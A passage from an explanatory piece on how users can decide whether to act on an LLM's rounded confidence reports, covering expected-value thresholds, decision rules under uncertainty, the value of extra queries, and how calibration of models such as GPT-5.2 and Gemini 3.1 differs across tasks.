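Suppose a user gains $1 by acting on a right answer and loses $2 by acting on a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, acting gains 3p − 2 dollars on average, so the user should act only if p is above two thirds, as with a penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer. If the model rounds to tens and says "about 70%", p could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, even if the model's beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The average result of acting could then be anywhere from a loss of 5 cents to a gain of 25 cents.

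The range doesn't determine the choice, so the user needs a rule for choosing without knowing p. A cautious user acts only if the whole range is above the threshold. This user doesn't act, because in the worst case acting loses 5 cents on average, while doing nothing loses nothing. Another user might compare how much worse each option could be than the better choice. That user acts, because acting is at most 5 cents worse, while not acting could be 25 cents worse. Someone who considers all values in the range equally likely also acts, because the average gain is 10 cents. This last rule gives the same choice as taking the 70% at face value.

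Another option is to ask the model a further question, ideally about the threshold itself. The scoring rule with a penalty of 2 points sets that threshold at exactly two thirds. If the model reliably follows the rule, which many models don't, its choice to answer or abstain shows which side of the threshold its probability is on, and no more precise estimate is needed.

The further question may not be worth much, though. If all values from 65% to 75% are equally likely, the belief is below two thirds in one case out of six, and acting in those cases loses 2.5 cents on average. Knowing which side of the threshold the belief is on would therefore save the second and third users about 0.4 cents per decision. At these stakes, the time taken by a short extra query might be worth more than the saving. If the amounts were a million times larger, the same information would be worth about $4,000.

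Rounding leaves a decision open only when the threshold falls inside the range of beliefs that round to the reported number. If a system rounds to the nearest 10 and the threshold is two thirds, a user would not act on a report of 60 and would act on a report of 80. Only reports of 70 leave the decision open, but they are half of all answers in the constructed record, so the share of beliefs above the threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Heaping can leave more decisions open. For a user who needs 98% certainty, Gemini's reports of 100 would leave the decision open even if it rounded to the nearest 5, and they made up 68.4% of its reports.

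The user may be able to decide without knowing the model's belief, because a record of past answers can show how often answers marked 70 are right. If 70% of 500 such answers were right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%, which still includes the two-thirds threshold for acting. With 1,000 answers and the same accuracy, the interval runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%, which is above the threshold, so the user can act. This accuracy is an average over all answers marked 70, so the user will still act on some that finer rounding would have ruled out.

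The earlier answers also have to come from similar questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy at its highest confidence level was within 0.8 points of its stated confidence. On Dai and Wang's questions, the same model's most common report was 10 points too high. In the proof test, Gemini 3.1 was off by 12 points at its highest level, and the largest errors at other levels were 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 for Gemini. Checking only GPT-5.2's most confident answers about proofs would not have revealed its errors at other confidence levels or on Dai and Wang's questions.
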